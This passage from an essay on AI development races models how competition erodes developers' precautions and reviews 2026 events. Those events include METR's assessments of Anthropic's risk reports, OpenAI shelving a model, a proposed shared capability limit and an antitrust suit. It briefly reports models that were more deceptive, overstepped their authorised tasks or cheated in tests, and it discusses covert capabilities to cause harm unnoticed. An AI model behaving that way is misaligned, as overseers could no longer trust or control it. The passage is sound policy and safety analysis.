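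In general, the leader's level of precautions equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the enmity in this example doubles the leader's precautions to 0.6. More rivals make the race more dangerous because the best two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1).

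If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a precaution level of 1/(*ne*), again capped at 1. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win, so it gives up less by taking a risk to improve its chances. The table shows how often the winner avoids disaster, calculated from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities known | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities known |
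|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 100% | 58% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% | 67% | 47% |
| 5 | 20% | 17% | 40% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 20% | 18% |

Knowing more makes the teams less safe on average, because two teams that discover they are closely matched both have a reason to cut precautions. Teams take more precautions when skill affects the result more than skipping precautions does. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 4, for example, five teams with full enmity and no information would choose precautions of 0.8 instead of 0.2.

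The percentages aren't forecasts, and the result depends heavily on a few assumptions. The model assumes a single race in which the first team to finish takes everything, whereas real developers have released one AI model after another without any of them ending the competition. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but reliability can help sell a product, as it seems to have done for Salesforce. The teams can't make agreements or check on each other, and there are no courts to hold them liable. Liability changed the choices in the two-firm game, but it would deter little if the disaster left nobody able to sue or pay.

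### How much safety limited capability provided in 2026

Recent evidence that limited capability makes a model safer comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that its models as of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and considered Anthropic's risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence.

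Anthropic also relies on limited capability. The first of the eight claims in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing). One limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes or might change suddenly as models grow.

Jurkovic and colleagues' review was light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing and their conclusions did not change. Their finding supports the idea that a less capable model is safer, but it doesn't show that a company will keep a model that way. If the only safeguard is that a model can't do something yet, the protection lasts only until its successor can do it.

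A second review shows how quickly that may happen. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November, after METR had seen much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous risk report. A company that sets its own limit can move it for good reasons, such as new evidence, but also for bad ones.

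### When OpenAI held back a model

In September 2026 OpenAI, acting alone, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its top models that month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", in an essay quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

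So a developer can hold back a finished model without an agreement, even while its rivals keep selling theirs. The race model allows for this if the developer has a large enough lead or doesn't expect one release to decide the race. But OpenAI delayed a release rather than settling for a less capable product. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available to the public.

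The delay may have made customers safer. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated less often than any other model in Gray Swan's tests, and some weaker models cheated far more. But without comparable results for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the extra time helped. The episode also doesn't show how long OpenAI would wait if a rival were pulling ahead.

### The proposal for a shared limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit to capability. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman made the broader case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still think building smarter AI is imperative, but want to limit how far it may exceed human ability. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's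 abilities improve, and that developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit.

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of text once it has finished pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely fragments. OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of the training data, and reports the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1, so a small change in perplexity can correspond to a large change in ability.

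Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies' perplexity scores aren't comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. Perplexity also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, but their loss is almost the same, about 0.904, so a limit on perplexity that allowed one would allow the other.

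Kaplan's main worry is that developers who reached the limit would put their effort into reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues have the same concern about training by reward. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore push developers towards the systems that advocates of tool AI and Scientist AI most want to avoid. It also would not restrict autonomy or authority, so a model under the limit could still run unsupervised with access to a company's bank account.

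The race model suggests two more difficulties. Developers can't enforce a limit without measuring each other's models, but in the race model, knowing each other's capabilities makes teams less safe if the agreement fails. A limit also gives slower developers time to catch up with the leader, so when it loosens, the next race starts with almost no gap between them. Safeguards before each step could prevent a rush if someone checks them. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay names an outside body to check them, while Kaplan raised the possibility of independent evaluators working inside the companies.

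The exchange shows that two leading rivals will publicly discuss limits and reveal figures they used to keep private. They haven't agreed on a number or a measure, so the exchange is not yet evidence that coordinated restraint works.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had reached an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slower AI development. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The lawsuit doesn't prove that any such agreement existed, or that a court would treat a safety agreement like price-fixing.

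Shared restraint carries a legal risk that a company acting alone largely avoids. American competition law generally lets a firm decide to delay a product, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1, but an agreement between rivals to hold products back could violate it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the competition experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress could avoid much of the problem by setting the limit itself, because companies would then not need to agree on one with each other.
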